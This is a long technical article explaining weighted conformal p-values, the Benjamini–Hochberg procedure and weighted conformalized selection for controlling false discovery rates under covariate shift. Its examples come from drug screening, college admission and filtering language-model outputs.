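# Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès's weighted conformal p-values: selecting cases when test data differ from calibration data

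## The selection problem and the covariate shift assumption

Weighted conformal p-values are a statistical tool for deciding which of a prediction model's outputs to act on. Ying Jin, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, and Emmanuel Candès, a statistician and mathematician at Stanford, use them for this purpose in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023), which *Biometrika* published in 2026.

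Jin and Candès address a common problem. A model has scored thousands of new cases whose outcomes are still unknown, and following up on each one takes time or money. The user wants a shortlist, and wants to set in advance what share of it may turn out to be wrong. Their method does this with any prediction model, good or bad, and without assuming that the data follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. With a bad model, the list should be short or empty, but the error limit should still hold. A mismatch between the new cases and the old ones is more dangerous, because it can push the share of errors above the limit.

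Drug discovery shows how such a mismatch arises. A laboratory has measured how strongly some compounds bind to a target protein, and a model predicts the binding of thousands of untested ones. Chemists rarely choose the tested compounds at random. An experimenter who favours a certain structure tests more compounds that have it, and those results become the labelled data for the next round of screening. College admission has a more severe version of this problem. A college may want applicants who are likely to graduate within four years, but it knows the outcome only for students it admitted. Even if the applicant pool never changed, the college would have to rank all applicants using records of admitted students.

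The *calibration data* are n labelled cases, each with inputs X and a known outcome Y, held out from model training. The *test units* are the m new cases, with known inputs and unknown outcomes. Each test unit has a *threshold* c, and selecting the unit is correct if its outcome exceeds c. For graduation, coded 0 or 1, the threshold can be 0.5. Thresholds can also differ between units. In one of their drug experiments, Jin and Candès asked whether a compound binds to its target more strongly than 80% of the training compounds with the same target. Comparing a test unit with the calibration data gives a *p-value* between 0 and 1, and a small p-value is evidence that the unit's outcome exceeds its threshold.

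### Why average accuracy does not protect a shortlist

Suppose 30 of 1,000 molecules are active, and a model flags 60 molecules, 20 of them correctly. With 40 false calls and 10 missed active molecules, the model is right about 95% of the molecules, but two-thirds of its shortlist is wrong. When interesting cases are rare, the many easy negatives dominate the average, and the errors can be concentrated in the few cases people would act on.

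More careful methods of measuring uncertainty have the same problem. Conformal prediction, a standard technique, gives each case a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%, averaged over all cases. Some drug researchers have shortlisted the compounds whose set contains only "active". Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, tried this on molecules screened against HIV, about 3% of which are active. The sets met their 90% target almost exactly, yet about 80% of the shortlisted molecules were inactive. At a 99% target, more than 35% were still inactive. Most molecules had received the set "active or inactive", which cannot be wrong, so all the permitted errors fell on the few molecules with a definite answer. Jin's lecture announcement, *Model-free selective inference with conformal prediction*, identifies this as the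 winner's curse, in which the cases that look best on noisy evidence are disproportionately those that noise has made look better than they are.

One crude remedy is to require far more confidence in each selection. With 1,000 test units and a tolerance of 10%, each selection would need 99.99% confidence. This limits the chance of making any wrong selection, but in the HIV data it found many fewer active molecules than Jin and Candès's method, which limits the share of selections that are wrong.

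### What a false discovery rate of 10% means

The share in question is the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected fraction of selected units whose outcome does not exceed the threshold:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\#\{\text{selected units with } Y_j\le c_j\}}{\max\{1,\ \#\{\text{selected units}\}\}}\right].$$

The user picks a limit q, such as 10%, and the method must keep the FDR at or below it. The maximum in the denominator makes the fraction zero when nothing is selected. The FDR is a reasonable way to count errors if each follow-up costs about the same, as with laboratory tests or job interviews. It ignores good cases left off the list. A user who worries more about those can flip the sign of the outcome and limit the share of good cases among those screened out.

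The expectation is an average over repeated draws of both the calibration data and the test units. If a laboratory could repeat the procedure many times with fresh data, the error shares of its shortlists would average 10% or less, but in any single run the share may be 2% or 25%. For example, a procedure that selects nothing nine times out of ten and produces an entirely wrong list the tenth time has an FDR of exactly 10%. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, treat this as a limitation, since practitioners usually want to know about the dataset in front of them. They also warn against choosing q after seeing the results, because a user who finds too few cases at 5% and moves to 10% loses the guarantee.

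A 10% FDR also does not mean that each selected case has a 10% chance of being wrong. A shortlist mixes strong candidates with marginal ones, and the marginal ones are usually riskier. Jin's lecture slides, *Model-free selective inference and applications to drug discovery*, describe a 10% FDR as "90% active" drugs or "90% trustworthy" outputs from a language model. This shorthand is handy, but it leaves out the fact that FDR is an average, and a doctor deciding about one patient should not read it as that patient's odds.

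### Exchangeability and the earlier method

The 2022 preprint, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023, solves the selection problem for calibration and test data that are *exchangeable*. Data are exchangeable when shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged: for every permutation σ of the case numbers,

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+m})\ \text{has the same distribution as}\ (Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n+m)}),$$

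where Z stands for a case's inputs and outcome together. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. So does a random sample from a fixed compound library, with the untested remainder as the test units.

Exchangeability matters because it makes ranks predictable. Each case gets a *score* V(x, y) that never decreases in y, such as the outcome minus the model's prediction. With 99 calibration cases, one test unit and no ties, the test unit's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the five lowest with probability 5%, whatever the model. The test unit's outcome is unknown, so Jin and Candès replace it with the threshold c and rank V(x, c) instead. If the unit is a bad choice, meaning that its outcome is at or below c, this score is at least as high as its true score, so its rank can only go up. The chance that a unit is a bad choice and gets one of the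 five lowest ranks is therefore at most 5%. The p-value is the rank divided by 100. The 5% limit does not hold among bad choices alone. In one of Jin and Candès's examples, more than 9% of them have a p-value of 0.05 or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard rule for handling many p-values at once, then sets how small a p-value must be for selection.

Jin and Candès proved that this keeps the FDR at or below q for any prediction model and any number of cases. On the HIV data, the average error share in Jin's slides was 9.6% at a limit of 10% and 19.6% at a limit of 20%. The procedure selected few molecules when the limit was strict. At the 10% limit it selected about 26 per run and found roughly 8% of the active ones, compared with about 240 and 41% at a limit of 50%.

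All of this depends on the test units resembling the calibration data. Suppose a library holds two chemical families, and a model gives its top scores to the same share of each. Among the top scorers, 95% of family A are active but only 50% of family B. If nine-tenths of the calibration compounds came from family A, 9.5% of the top scorers among them fail, which is within a user's 10% limit. If nine-tenths of the new compounds come from family B, 45.5% of those selected fail, even though the model and the chemistry of each family are unchanged.

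Other changes can do comparable damage. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) analyses a version of the 2023 method when bad cases become more common but keep the same distribution of scores. If bad cases make up 20% of the calibration data and 80% of the test units, the FDR can approach 40% at a nominal limit of 10% in the worst case for large samples. *Toward reliable false discovery rate control in classification problems under distribution shift* (Borevskiy and Kertesz-Farkas, 2026) points out that a shift can also make the selection needlessly strict, so a user cannot assume that the actual FDR will be above the nominal limit or below it.

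### The covariate shift assumption

No method can correct for every conceivable difference between old and new cases. Jin and Candès restrict themselves to *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays the same. Write P for the distribution of the calibration data and Q for that of the test units. The assumption is that some function w satisfies

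$$\frac{dQ}{dP}(x,y)=w(x).$$

The left side is the ratio of how common a pair (x, y) is among test units to how common it is in the calibration data. In general this ratio could depend on both x and y. It splits into two factors,

$$\frac{dQ}{dP}(x,y)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\times\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)},$$

with lower-case letters for densities, and the assumption says that the second factor is always 1. What remains is the *weight* w(x), which measures how much more common the input x is among test units than in the calibration data. In the example of the two chemical families, the weight is 9 for family B and 1/9 for family A. Counting each tested compound according to its weight gives a failure rate of about 46% among the top scorers, the correct figure for the new compounds. Weighted conformal p-values apply the same correction to the ranks.

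Selection on recorded features satisfies the covariate shift assumption. Suppose a laboratory tested each compound in a library with a probability π(x) that depends only on its recorded structure x, and now wants to screen compounds from the library at large. Among compounds with the same x, the tested ones are a random sample, so their outcomes are representative. The calibration distribution is therefore proportional to Q(x, y)π(x), and the weight is proportional to 1/π(x), so structures that the chemists rarely tested get large weights. The argument holds however strongly the chemists preferred some structures to others, provided that every kind of compound among the new ones had some chance of being tested.

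The covariate shift assumption fails if selection depends on an unrecorded factor that also affects the outcome. For example, half of the applicants with identical recorded grades might be highly motivated and graduate at a rate of 90%, while the other half graduate at a rate of 50%. Interviewers can partly tell them apart, and the college admits 80% of the motivated applicants and 20% of the rest, but it doesn't record the interviewers' impressions. Of all applicants with these grades, 70% would graduate, compared with 82% of those admitted. To make the admitted students representative of the applicants, one would have to weight graduates by 0.85 and non-graduates by 1.67. A weight that depends only on grades is the same for both groups, so no choice of w can make this correction. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a paper on evaluating predictions under shift, describes how the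 observed relation between inputs and outcomes can differ from the true one when past decisions determine whose outcomes are observed.

If the college had recorded the interview results and included them in X, the assumption would hold. But it would then have to interview every new applicant before the model could rank them, which defeats much of the purpose of screening. Unrecorded selection that has no bearing on the outcome, such as a lottery among applicants with equal grades, does no harm. Jin and Candès acknowledge that other kinds of shift occur in practice, but argue that covariate shift covers many important cases. Whether it covers a particular case depends on how people gathered the labelled data, and a user who doesn't know how they did so has little reason to be confident that the assumption holds.

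### Deciding when to trust a model

Jin describes one strand of her research as the confident deployment of black-box prediction models in critical domains. On the *Research areas* page of her website, she asks "When can their outputs be trusted?" and lists among her aims policies for trusting a model on some cases and deferring on others. But users build such a policy on cases with known answers and apply it to cases without them. If the two groups differ, the policy may approve far more bad outputs than its stated limit allows, and nobody will notice until the outcomes are known.

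*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies the same logic to generated text, to decide which outputs of a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, are fit for use. "Alignment" here means any property the user can check against a reference answer. For example, a generated chest X-ray report counted as aligned if it agreed with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. A second, much smaller model learns to predict alignment from signs such as how much the foundation model's answers to a repeated question vary. Conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then pick the outputs to trust, and people review the rest. On trivia questions, with a 5% limit on the FDR, the procedure selected about half of the correct answers from the language model LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. Using the models' own stated confidence without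 adjustment let through more errors than the limit allowed.

Conformal Alignment's theorem assumes exchangeability. A hospital that calibrates it on last year's scans and then opens a clinic with sicker patients no longer meets this assumption, even if the reports look as fluent as before. Jin's later work with Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik on medical models, summarised in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, relies on labelled calibration data from the setting where doctors will use the model. Fresh local labels are the safest answer to a shift when a user can get them, but a college choosing among this year's applicants would have to wait four years for them.

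## Computing the p-values and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg rule

Suppose a model predicts that a compound's binding strength will exceed the threshold by 3 units. That margin is less convincing if the model often overshoots by more than 3. The weighted conformal p-value estimates how often this happens, reweighting the calibration cases to match the mix of inputs among the test units.

Write V_i for the score of calibration case i, computed from its known outcome, and V̂ for the score of test unit j at its threshold, V(X, c). Jin and Candès define the p-value as

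$$p_j=\frac{L+w(X)}{W+w(X)},\qquad L=\sum_{i:\,V_i<\hat V}w(X_i),\qquad W=\sum_{i\le n}w(X_i).$$

Here W is the total weight of the calibration cases, and L is the weight of those that score below the test unit. If the score is the outcome minus the prediction, these are the cases where the model overshot by more than the test unit's margin. w(X) is the test unit's weight. Without it, a unit that scored below every calibration case would get a p-value of zero, which no finite sample can justify. The denominator is the total weight of all n + 1 cases. When every weight is 1, the formula gives the unweighted p-value, the unit's rank divided by n + 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change the p-value, so a laboratory only needs to know how much more likely it was to test some structures than others.

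This version assumes that no calibration score exactly equals V̂. When there are ties, Jin and Candès add the weight of the tied calibration cases to the unit's own weight, then multiply the sum by a random number between 0 and 1.

### An example with ten calibration cases

Suppose inputs are either common or rare. Common inputs make up 80% of the calibration data and 50% of the test units, so their weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Rare inputs make up the other 20% and 50%, so their weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. There are eight common calibration cases and two rare ones, with a total weight of 10. Test units 1 and 2 are common and score below every calibration case. Unit 3 is rare and scores above only one calibration case, which is common.

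| Test unit | Calibration weight below it | Own weight | Total weight | Weighted p-value | Unweighted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (common) | 0 | 0.625 | 10.625 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| 2 (common) | 0 | 0.625 | 10.625 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| 3 (rare) | 0.625 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 0.182 |

The weights strengthen the evidence for units 1 and 2 but weaken it for unit 3, because only two calibration cases resemble unit 3. Even if unit 3 had scored below all ten calibration cases, its p-value would have been 2.5/12.5 = 0.2.

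### Why the p-value is valid for one unit

The justification comes from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), who introduced the weighting for prediction intervals in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Put the n calibration cases and the test unit, with its true outcome, into one pool and forget which case is which. If case i is the test unit, it came from the test distribution Q and the others came from the calibration distribution P. The likelihood of the pool is then

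$$q(z_i)\prod_{k\ne i}p(z_k)=w(x_i)\prod_{k}p(z_k).$$

The product on the right is the same whichever case is the test unit, so it cancels, and

$$\Pr(\text{the test unit is case } i\mid\text{the pool})=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n+1}w(x_k)}.$$

Every case in the pool is equally likely to be the test unit if there is no shift, but under a shift the probabilities are proportional to the weights. In the example, the pool for unit 1 has nine common cases and two rare ones. Each common case has a 5.9% chance of being the test unit, and each rare case 23.5%.

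If we compute the p-value from the test unit's true score instead of its score at the threshold, the result, p*, is the share of the pool's total weight held by the test unit and every case that scores below it. p* is at most t only if the test unit is one of the lowest-scoring cases that together hold no more than a share t of the weight. Its chance of being one of them equals the share they hold, so the probability that p* ≤ t is at most t.

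Nobody can compute p*, because the outcome is unknown. But since the score never decreases in y, the actual p-value of a bad choice is at least as large as p*. Therefore

$$\Pr(p_j\le t\ \text{ and }\ Y_{n+j}\le c_{n+j})\le t\qquad\text{for every } t\in[0,1].$$

This guarantee holds for any model trained on separate data and any number of calibration cases, if the covariate shift assumption holds and the weights are correct. In practice, users often have to estimate the weights, and then the guarantee is only approximate.

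Tibshirani and Barber's team tested the same reweighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They built prediction intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes, then resampled the test data to create a known shift. Over 5,000 random splits, the unweighted intervals contained 82.2% of outcomes on average, and the weighted ones contained 90.8%.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

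The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) chooses the shortlist by setting one cutoff for all m p-values. It sorts them from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and selects the units with the k smallest p-values.

In the example, with q = 0.2 and three test units, the limits are 0.067, 0.133 and 0.2. The sorted weighted p-values are 0.059, 0.059 and 0.25. The second is below its limit and the third is above, so BH selects units 1 and 2. The unweighted p-values are 0.091, 0.091 and 0.182. The third is below 0.2, so BH selects all three units, even though the smallest p-value is above the first limit.

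Ignoring the shift therefore adds a rare unit to the list based on calibration data that come mostly from common units. Jin and Candès prove that BH with unweighted p-values still controls an error rate under covariate shift, but one that weights each wrong selection by 1/w(x). Here, wrongly selecting a rare unit would count as 0.4 and wrongly selecting a common one as 1.6. Few users would want this error rate, because it gives the least weight to errors on the inputs that the calibration data cover worst.

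The limits qk/m follow from the guarantee for one unit. At a fixed cutoff t, the expected number of bad choices is at most mt. If k units have p-values at or below t, mt/k is a conservative estimate of the share of bad choices among them. This estimate is at most q when t ≤ qk/m, and BH uses the largest cutoff that meets this condition.

This reasoning is incomplete because BH computes its cutoff from the same p-values. All test units are compared with one set of calibration cases, and an unlucky set could both make the bad units' p-values too small and raise the cutoff. Whether BH controls the false discovery rate depends on the kind of dependence the shared calibration data create among the p-values.

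### Positive dependence, and how weights can break it

Without weights, the p-values are positively correlated because they all use the same calibration cases. If those cases happen to have high scores, fewer of them fall below any test unit's score, and every p-value goes down. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) worked out this dependence in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, for the related task of spotting cases that don't come from the calibration distribution. For two test cases that do come from it, the correlation between the p-values is exactly 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001 with 1,000 calibration cases.

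Even a correlation this weak can matter. Fisher's combination test, a standard way to combine several p-values into one, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues proved that when there are three times as many test units as calibration cases, the test's false alarm rate approaches 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%. BH does not have this problem, because the p-values have a property called *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS).

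To define it, call a set D of p-value vectors increasing if raising any coordinate of a vector in D never takes the vector out of D. The p-values are PRDS on a subset I of the units if, for every unit i in I and every increasing set D,

$$\Pr\big((p_1,\dots,p_m)\in D\mid p_i=x\big)\ \text{ never decreases as } x \text{ increases.}$$

Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH controls the FDR in finite samples when the p-values are PRDS on the units that should not be selected. Roughly, PRDS means that learning that one p-value is large never makes large values of the others less likely. Bates and colleagues showed that unweighted conformal p-values have this property, and Jin and Candès extended the argument to selection.

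Changing the weight of one calibration case can raise some p-values and lower others. In the example, suppose the lowest-scoring calibration case had been rare instead of common, with the same score. The total calibration weight would rise from 10 to 11.875. Units 1 and 2 score below that case, so the extra weight enters only their denominators, and their p-values fall from 0.059 to 0.05. Unit 3 scores above it, so the extra weight enters its numerator too, and its p-value rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The unweighted p-values would not change, since they give every calibration case a weight of one.

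Jin and Candès used this effect to prove that weighted conformal p-values are not always PRDS. Their counterexample has two calibration cases, weights between 0.5 and 1.5, and scores equal to minus the weight. If the p-values were PRDS, the probability that unit 1's p-value is at most 0.1 could not be higher when unit 2's is at least 0.9 than when it is at least 0.6. But it rises from 7.40% to 7.60%. Jin and Candès expect PRDS to fail mainly when high weights go with low scores, as in this example.

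The violation of PRDS is tiny, and PRDS is sufficient but not necessary for BH to control the FDR. BH with weighted p-values kept the FDR within its limit in all of Jin and Candès's experiments, and they call it a reasonable option in practice. But for some time nobody knew whether it always controls the FDR.

### The guarantee for large samples

Jin and Candès did prove that the problem disappears as the calibration data grow. Suppose that the covariate shift assumption holds, that no weight exceeds some fixed constant, and that the thresholds are independent draws from one distribution (a single fixed threshold qualifies). Then for any fixed number of test units, the FDR of BH with weighted p-values has a limit of at most q as n goes to infinity:

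$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\mathrm{FDR}\le q.$$

The proof shows that with many calibration cases, randomness in the calibration data has almost no effect on the p-values. The weighted share of calibration scores below any value v converges to the probability that a test unit's true score falls below v. Because the weights are bounded, the unit's own weight becomes negligible next to the total. Each p-value then depends only on its own unit, so the p-values are effectively independent, and BH is known to work for independent p-values.

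The result also holds when the number of test units grows with n, as long as the error estimate is below q at some cutoff t. The error estimate is t divided by the share of test units with p-values below t. This condition requires a model good enough that the fraction of units BH selects doesn't shrink to zero as the number of units grows.

The bound on the weights limits when the theorem applies. Structures that a laboratory was very unlikely to test have very large weights, and if the probability of testing can be arbitrarily close to zero, the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not specify how large n must be, so it gives little guidance to a user with, for example, 500 calibration cases and a largest weight of 40.

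### How far BH can exceed its limit

Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, settled the finite-sample question by showing that BH with weighted conformal p-values can have an FDR above the target level q. The main counterexample has n = 80 calibration cases, m = 8 test units and q = 0.1. The weight ratio B, the largest weight divided by the smallest, is 137. The FDR is 1.136q, or about 11.4%. Lim computed it in exact arithmetic, so it has no simulation error.

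In the construction, about 85% of the test units have an ordinary input, and 96% of these are good choices. They all have the same score at their threshold, so their p-values nearly coincide. Another 13.5% have a heavily weighted input and are always bad choices, but that input makes up only 1.75% of the calibration data. In about a quarter of all calibration draws, none of the 80 calibration cases has this input, and the bad units' p-values are then too small. The good units' p-values also fall enough to pass the BH limits. Because there are so many good units, the cutoff rises in the same draws in which the bad units' p-values are most likely to fall below it.

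Lim also worked out how bad this can get. When B is at most n, the relative excess, FDR/q − 1, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{Bm}{nq}}$$

as long as this quantity is small. Lim found constructions that reach this order in a limiting model with a few very heavy inputs. The expression is easiest to understand at BH's strictest limit, q/m. Without weights, about nq/m calibration scores fall in the range that decides whether a p-value passes it, and a count of that size has a relative error of about √(m/(nq)). Uneven weights can multiply the variance by up to B. Four times as much calibration data therefore halves the worst case, while ten times as many test units roughly triples it.

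The proved bound has large constants, so Lim also offers a rule of thumb:

$$\frac{\mathrm{FDR}}{q}-1\ \le\ 0.17\sqrt{\frac{Bm}{nq}}.$$

This one is purely numerical. It covers the worst cases Lim's computer searches found, including 909 optimised configurations with q between 0.05 and 0.2 and up to 1,024 test units, but a worse configuration may exist. It applies only when B/n is at most 0.1, so it doesn't cover the counterexample above, where B/n is about 1.7.

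With n = 10,000, m = 100, B = 10 and q = 0.1, the quantity under the root is exactly 1, so the rule gives a relative excess of at most about 17%, or an FDR of at most 11.7% instead of 10%. This is probably pessimistic, since the worst cases found for 64 to 256 test units correspond to a constant near 0.054 and an excess of about 5%. The proved bound is nearly useless here, because in its simplest form it allows an FDR above 80%. With the same m and B, bringing the guaranteed excess down to 30% would take about 380,000 calibration cases.

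Most real data should give a smaller excess than any of these figures, because the worst cases need careful tuning. For a fixed distribution, the excess shrinks as slowly as 1/√n only if the good units' shared p-value exactly equals one of the BH limits. When every test unit is a bad choice, the excess is at most of order B/n for a fixed number of test units. This is consistent with Jin and Candès's experiments, in which they never saw a violation. With thousands of calibration cases, moderate weights and varied scores, plain BH seems a sensible default, at least for a user who would accept 11% instead of 10%.

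A more cautious user can run BH at a lower level. In the case above, Lim's rule of thumb implies that a level of about 8.4% should keep the FDR at 10%, although Lim did not rerun the worst cases at lowered levels. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction is safe under any dependence, but it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 100 test units, this lowers q from 10% to 1.9%, and the user would probably lose many good selections. When many units share a threshold, Lim recommends weighted conformalized selection (WCS), which Jin and Candès designed to keep the FDR at or below the original q in finite samples.

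## Selecting cases with exact control of the false discovery rate

WCS gives each test unit its own cutoff, while BH uses one cutoff for all of them. WCS then removes some of the units that passed. Jin and Candès provide an R package, ConfSelect, that runs the whole procedure.

### A separate cutoff for each unit

To set the cutoff for unit j, WCS recomputes the p-values of all the other test units as if unit j were one more calibration case. Write w_j for the weight of unit j, V̂_j for its score at its threshold, and L_ℓ for the weight of the calibration cases that score below unit ℓ. The *auxiliary p-value* of unit ℓ is

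$$p_\ell^{(j)}=\frac{L_\ell+w_j\,\mathbf 1\{\hat V_j<\hat V_\ell\}}{W+w_j},$$

where the indicator is 1 if unit j scores below unit ℓ and 0 otherwise. WCS then does the following for each j:

1. Set unit j's own p-value to zero and add it to the m − 1 auxiliary p-values.
2. Run BH on these m numbers at level q, and let R_j be the number of units it selects. Unit j is always one of them.
3. Pass unit j if its ordinary weighted p-value is at most qR_j/m.

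In the example with ten calibration cases and q = 0.2, the total weight for unit 1 is 10.625. Unit 2's auxiliary p-value is at most 0.059, and unit 3's is 1.25/10.625 = 0.118. With unit 1's value set to zero, all three values are below BH's last limit of 0.2, so R_1 = 3 and the cutoff is 0.2. Unit 1's p-value of 0.059 passes, and so does unit 2's. For unit 3, both auxiliary p-values are zero, so the cutoff is again 0.2, but unit 3's own p-value of 0.25 fails.

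### Pruning the list

Units 1 and 2 each passed a cutoff meant for a list of three, but the list now has only two. One wrong unit would make up half the list instead of a third, so each error would add more to the proportion of false discoveries than the cutoffs allowed for.

Jin and Candès offer three pruning rules. Each multiplies R_j by a number ξ_j between 0 and 1, and finds the largest r for which at least r of the passing units have ξ_jR_j ≤ r. Those units stay on the list. The rules differ only in how they choose ξ_j:

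| Pruning rule | Choice of ξ_j | Keeps both units | Keeps one | Keeps neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always 1 | Never | Never | Always |
| Homogeneous | One random number for all units | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Heterogeneous | A separate random number for each unit | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |

The last three columns give the probabilities in the example. Deterministic pruning selects nothing, because a unit with R_j = 3 can stay only if three units passed. Homogeneous pruning keeps both units whenever 3ξ ≤ 2, which happens two-thirds of the time. If unit 1 is a bad choice, it then makes up half the list, so it adds 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 to the expected error share, the amount its cutoff allowed for. Heterogeneous pruning gives the same total.

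Deterministic pruning can fail just as badly on long lists. If 50 units pass and every R_j is 51, it selects nothing, while homogeneous pruning keeps all 50 with probability 50/51. Jin and Candès also used WCS to find untreated people who would have done better with a treatment. The threshold was each person's actual result, and the unknown outcome was their result under treatment. In simulations with 250 calibration cases and 100 test units, deterministic pruning never selected anyone. They therefore recommend either of the random rules.

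With random pruning, two analysts with the same data and code can get different lists. Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, warn that added randomness can also tempt people to rerun a procedure until they like the result. In the example, a user who reran homogeneous pruning whenever it returned nothing would always end up with both units, so the pruning would not limit errors. The obvious safeguard is to fix the random seed before looking at any results and to report it.

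### The guarantee and its conditions

Jin and Candès prove that the FDR of WCS is at most q under all three pruning rules, whatever the numbers of calibration cases and test units. The theorem has these conditions:

- The calibration cases are independent draws from P, and the test units are independent draws from Q.
- The covariate shift assumption holds, and the user knows the weights, at least up to a constant factor.
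- The score never decreases in y, and the user built it without the calibration data or the test units.
- For each unit j, the calibration cases, unit j's inputs and outcome, and the other units' inputs and thresholds are all independent of one another.

The last condition mostly restricts the thresholds. A threshold can be fixed in advance or computed from separate training data. It can also be related to the unit's own outcome, as in the treatment example, where a person's results with and without treatment are usually similar. But setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of the calibration outcomes breaks the condition, because every threshold then depends on the calibration data.

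Independence is also a stronger requirement than exchangeability, which was enough for the earlier, unweighted method. A random sample from a fixed compound library is exchangeable but not independent, though this probably makes little difference if the library is large.

The theorem also requires scores without ties, although this condition is missing from its statement. Suppose a useless model gives every case the same score. No calibration case then scores below any test unit, so each unit's p-value is its own share of the weight. With enough calibration data these shares are tiny, and WCS selects every test unit. A model that gives only a few distinct scores could cause a milder version of this problem. Adding a little independent random noise to each case's score removes the ties.

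### Why the proof works

The proof first reduces the FDR to a sum over single units:

$$\mathrm{FDR}\le\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb E\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{p_j\le qR_j/m,\ Y_j\le c_j\}}{R_j}\right].$$

The denominator of the real error share is the length of the final list, which depends on every unit. Pruning lets us use R_j as the denominator of each term instead, so it is enough to show that each of the m terms is at most q/m.

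The next step replaces p_j with the oracle p-value p*_j, which uses the unit's true outcome. If unit j is a bad choice that passed its cutoff, this can't raise its score or its p-value. The auxiliary p-values of units that score above V̂_j don't change, because unit j already scored below them. For units at or below V̂_j, the auxiliary p-values can rise, but never above p_j, which is within the cutoff. BH therefore selects the same units, and R_j doesn't change.

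The final step uses the pool of the n calibration cases and unit j, with the labels removed. After the switch to true outcomes, the auxiliary p-value of unit ℓ is the share of the pool's weight that scores below unit ℓ. It doesn't matter which member of the pool is the test unit. So once we know the pool and the other test units, R_j is fixed, and the only remaining randomness in p*_j is which member is unit j. Its probability of being at most t is no more than t, as for a single unit, so each term is at most

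$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{qR_j/m}{R_j}\right]=\frac{q}{m}.$$

Adding up m such terms gives q. This argument doesn't work for BH with weighted p-values because unit ℓ's p-value uses its own weight and leaves out unit j, so exchanging unit j with a calibration case would also change the other units' p-values.

### The drug experiments

Jin and Candès tested WCS on two drug datasets, with 200 runs on each and false discovery rate limits of 10%, 20% and 50%. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew the selection probabilities. The experiments therefore show how the procedures behave when the weights are correct, but not how hard it is to estimate the weights accurately.

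The HIV screening data contain 41,127 molecules, each labelled as active or inactive. Jin and Candès trained a small neural network on 40% of them. They put each remaining molecule into the calibration data with a probability that rose with its predicted activity, up to 80%. This imitates chemists who test the most promising molecules first. BH with weighted p-values and all three versions of WCS kept the average error share within the limit, apart from random fluctuation.

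The DAVIS data record how strongly drugs bind to proteins, for 30,060 drug–target pairs. The model was trained on 20% of the pairs, and pairs with high predictions were again more likely to enter the calibration data. The test units were 5,000 of the remaining pairs. The threshold for each pair was the 80th percentile of binding strength among training pairs with the same target, or the 70th in a second version. All the procedures kept the FDR within its limit, as before. This is mildly reassuring about the independence condition, since many pairs share a drug or a target. Deterministic pruning did about as well as random pruning, so it doesn't always return an empty list.

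### Choosing the score

The choice of score made a large difference in DAVIS. Jin and Candès compared the residual score, y minus the prediction μ(x), with a *clipped* score:

$$V(x,y)=\begin{cases}M-\mu(x), & y>c,\\ c-\mu(x), & y\le c,\end{cases}$$

where M is so large that every good case scores above every bad one. With the clipped score, the FDR came very close to the limit and the *power*, the expected share of the good units that a procedure finds, was much higher. With the residual score, the FDR stayed far below the limit.

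To see why, suppose the threshold is 5 and a test unit has a prediction of 8, so its residual score at the threshold is −3. A calibration case with a prediction of 10 and an outcome of 6 has a residual score of −4. It counts as evidence against the test unit because the model overshot by 4, even though the case is good. Under the clipped score, only bad calibration cases with higher predictions than the unit's can count against it. Jin's slides describe this as pushing the calibration scores as high as possible, which makes the p-values smaller.

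Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of conformal selection in *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power*. They point out that putting the threshold in place of the unknown outcome inflates a bad unit's p-value, which reduces power. This is true of the residual score. With the clipped score, however, a bad unit has the same score at its threshold as at its true outcome, so the substitution doesn't inflate its p-value. Qin and colleagues also write that the clipped score does not readily extend to continuous outcomes, but it did extend to those in DAVIS. The clipped score does need a threshold for every calibration case. The treatment example lacks these thresholds, because nobody observed how the treated people would have done without treatment.

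Qin and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't use p-values. They estimate each unit's odds of being bad from its inputs, and choose the most lenient cutoff at which the share of bad cases among the selected calibration cases is at most q. They show that this has the best possible power in large samples if the model of the outcome is correct. They also extend the method to covariate shift. But its FDR control holds only in large samples, so it lacks the finite-sample guarantee that is the reason to use WCS. They find that the method performs about as well as the clipped score when outcomes equal a prediction plus noise that doesn't depend on the inputs.

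On the HIV data, the clipped and residual scores had similar power, probably because a residual score with a threshold of 0 already behaves like the clipped score when outcomes are coded 0 or 1. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, no good calibration case can score below a test unit. Thresholds of 0 and 0.5 define the same good cases, but 0 is the better choice for yes-or-no outcomes because it gives the test units lower scores and so smaller p-values.

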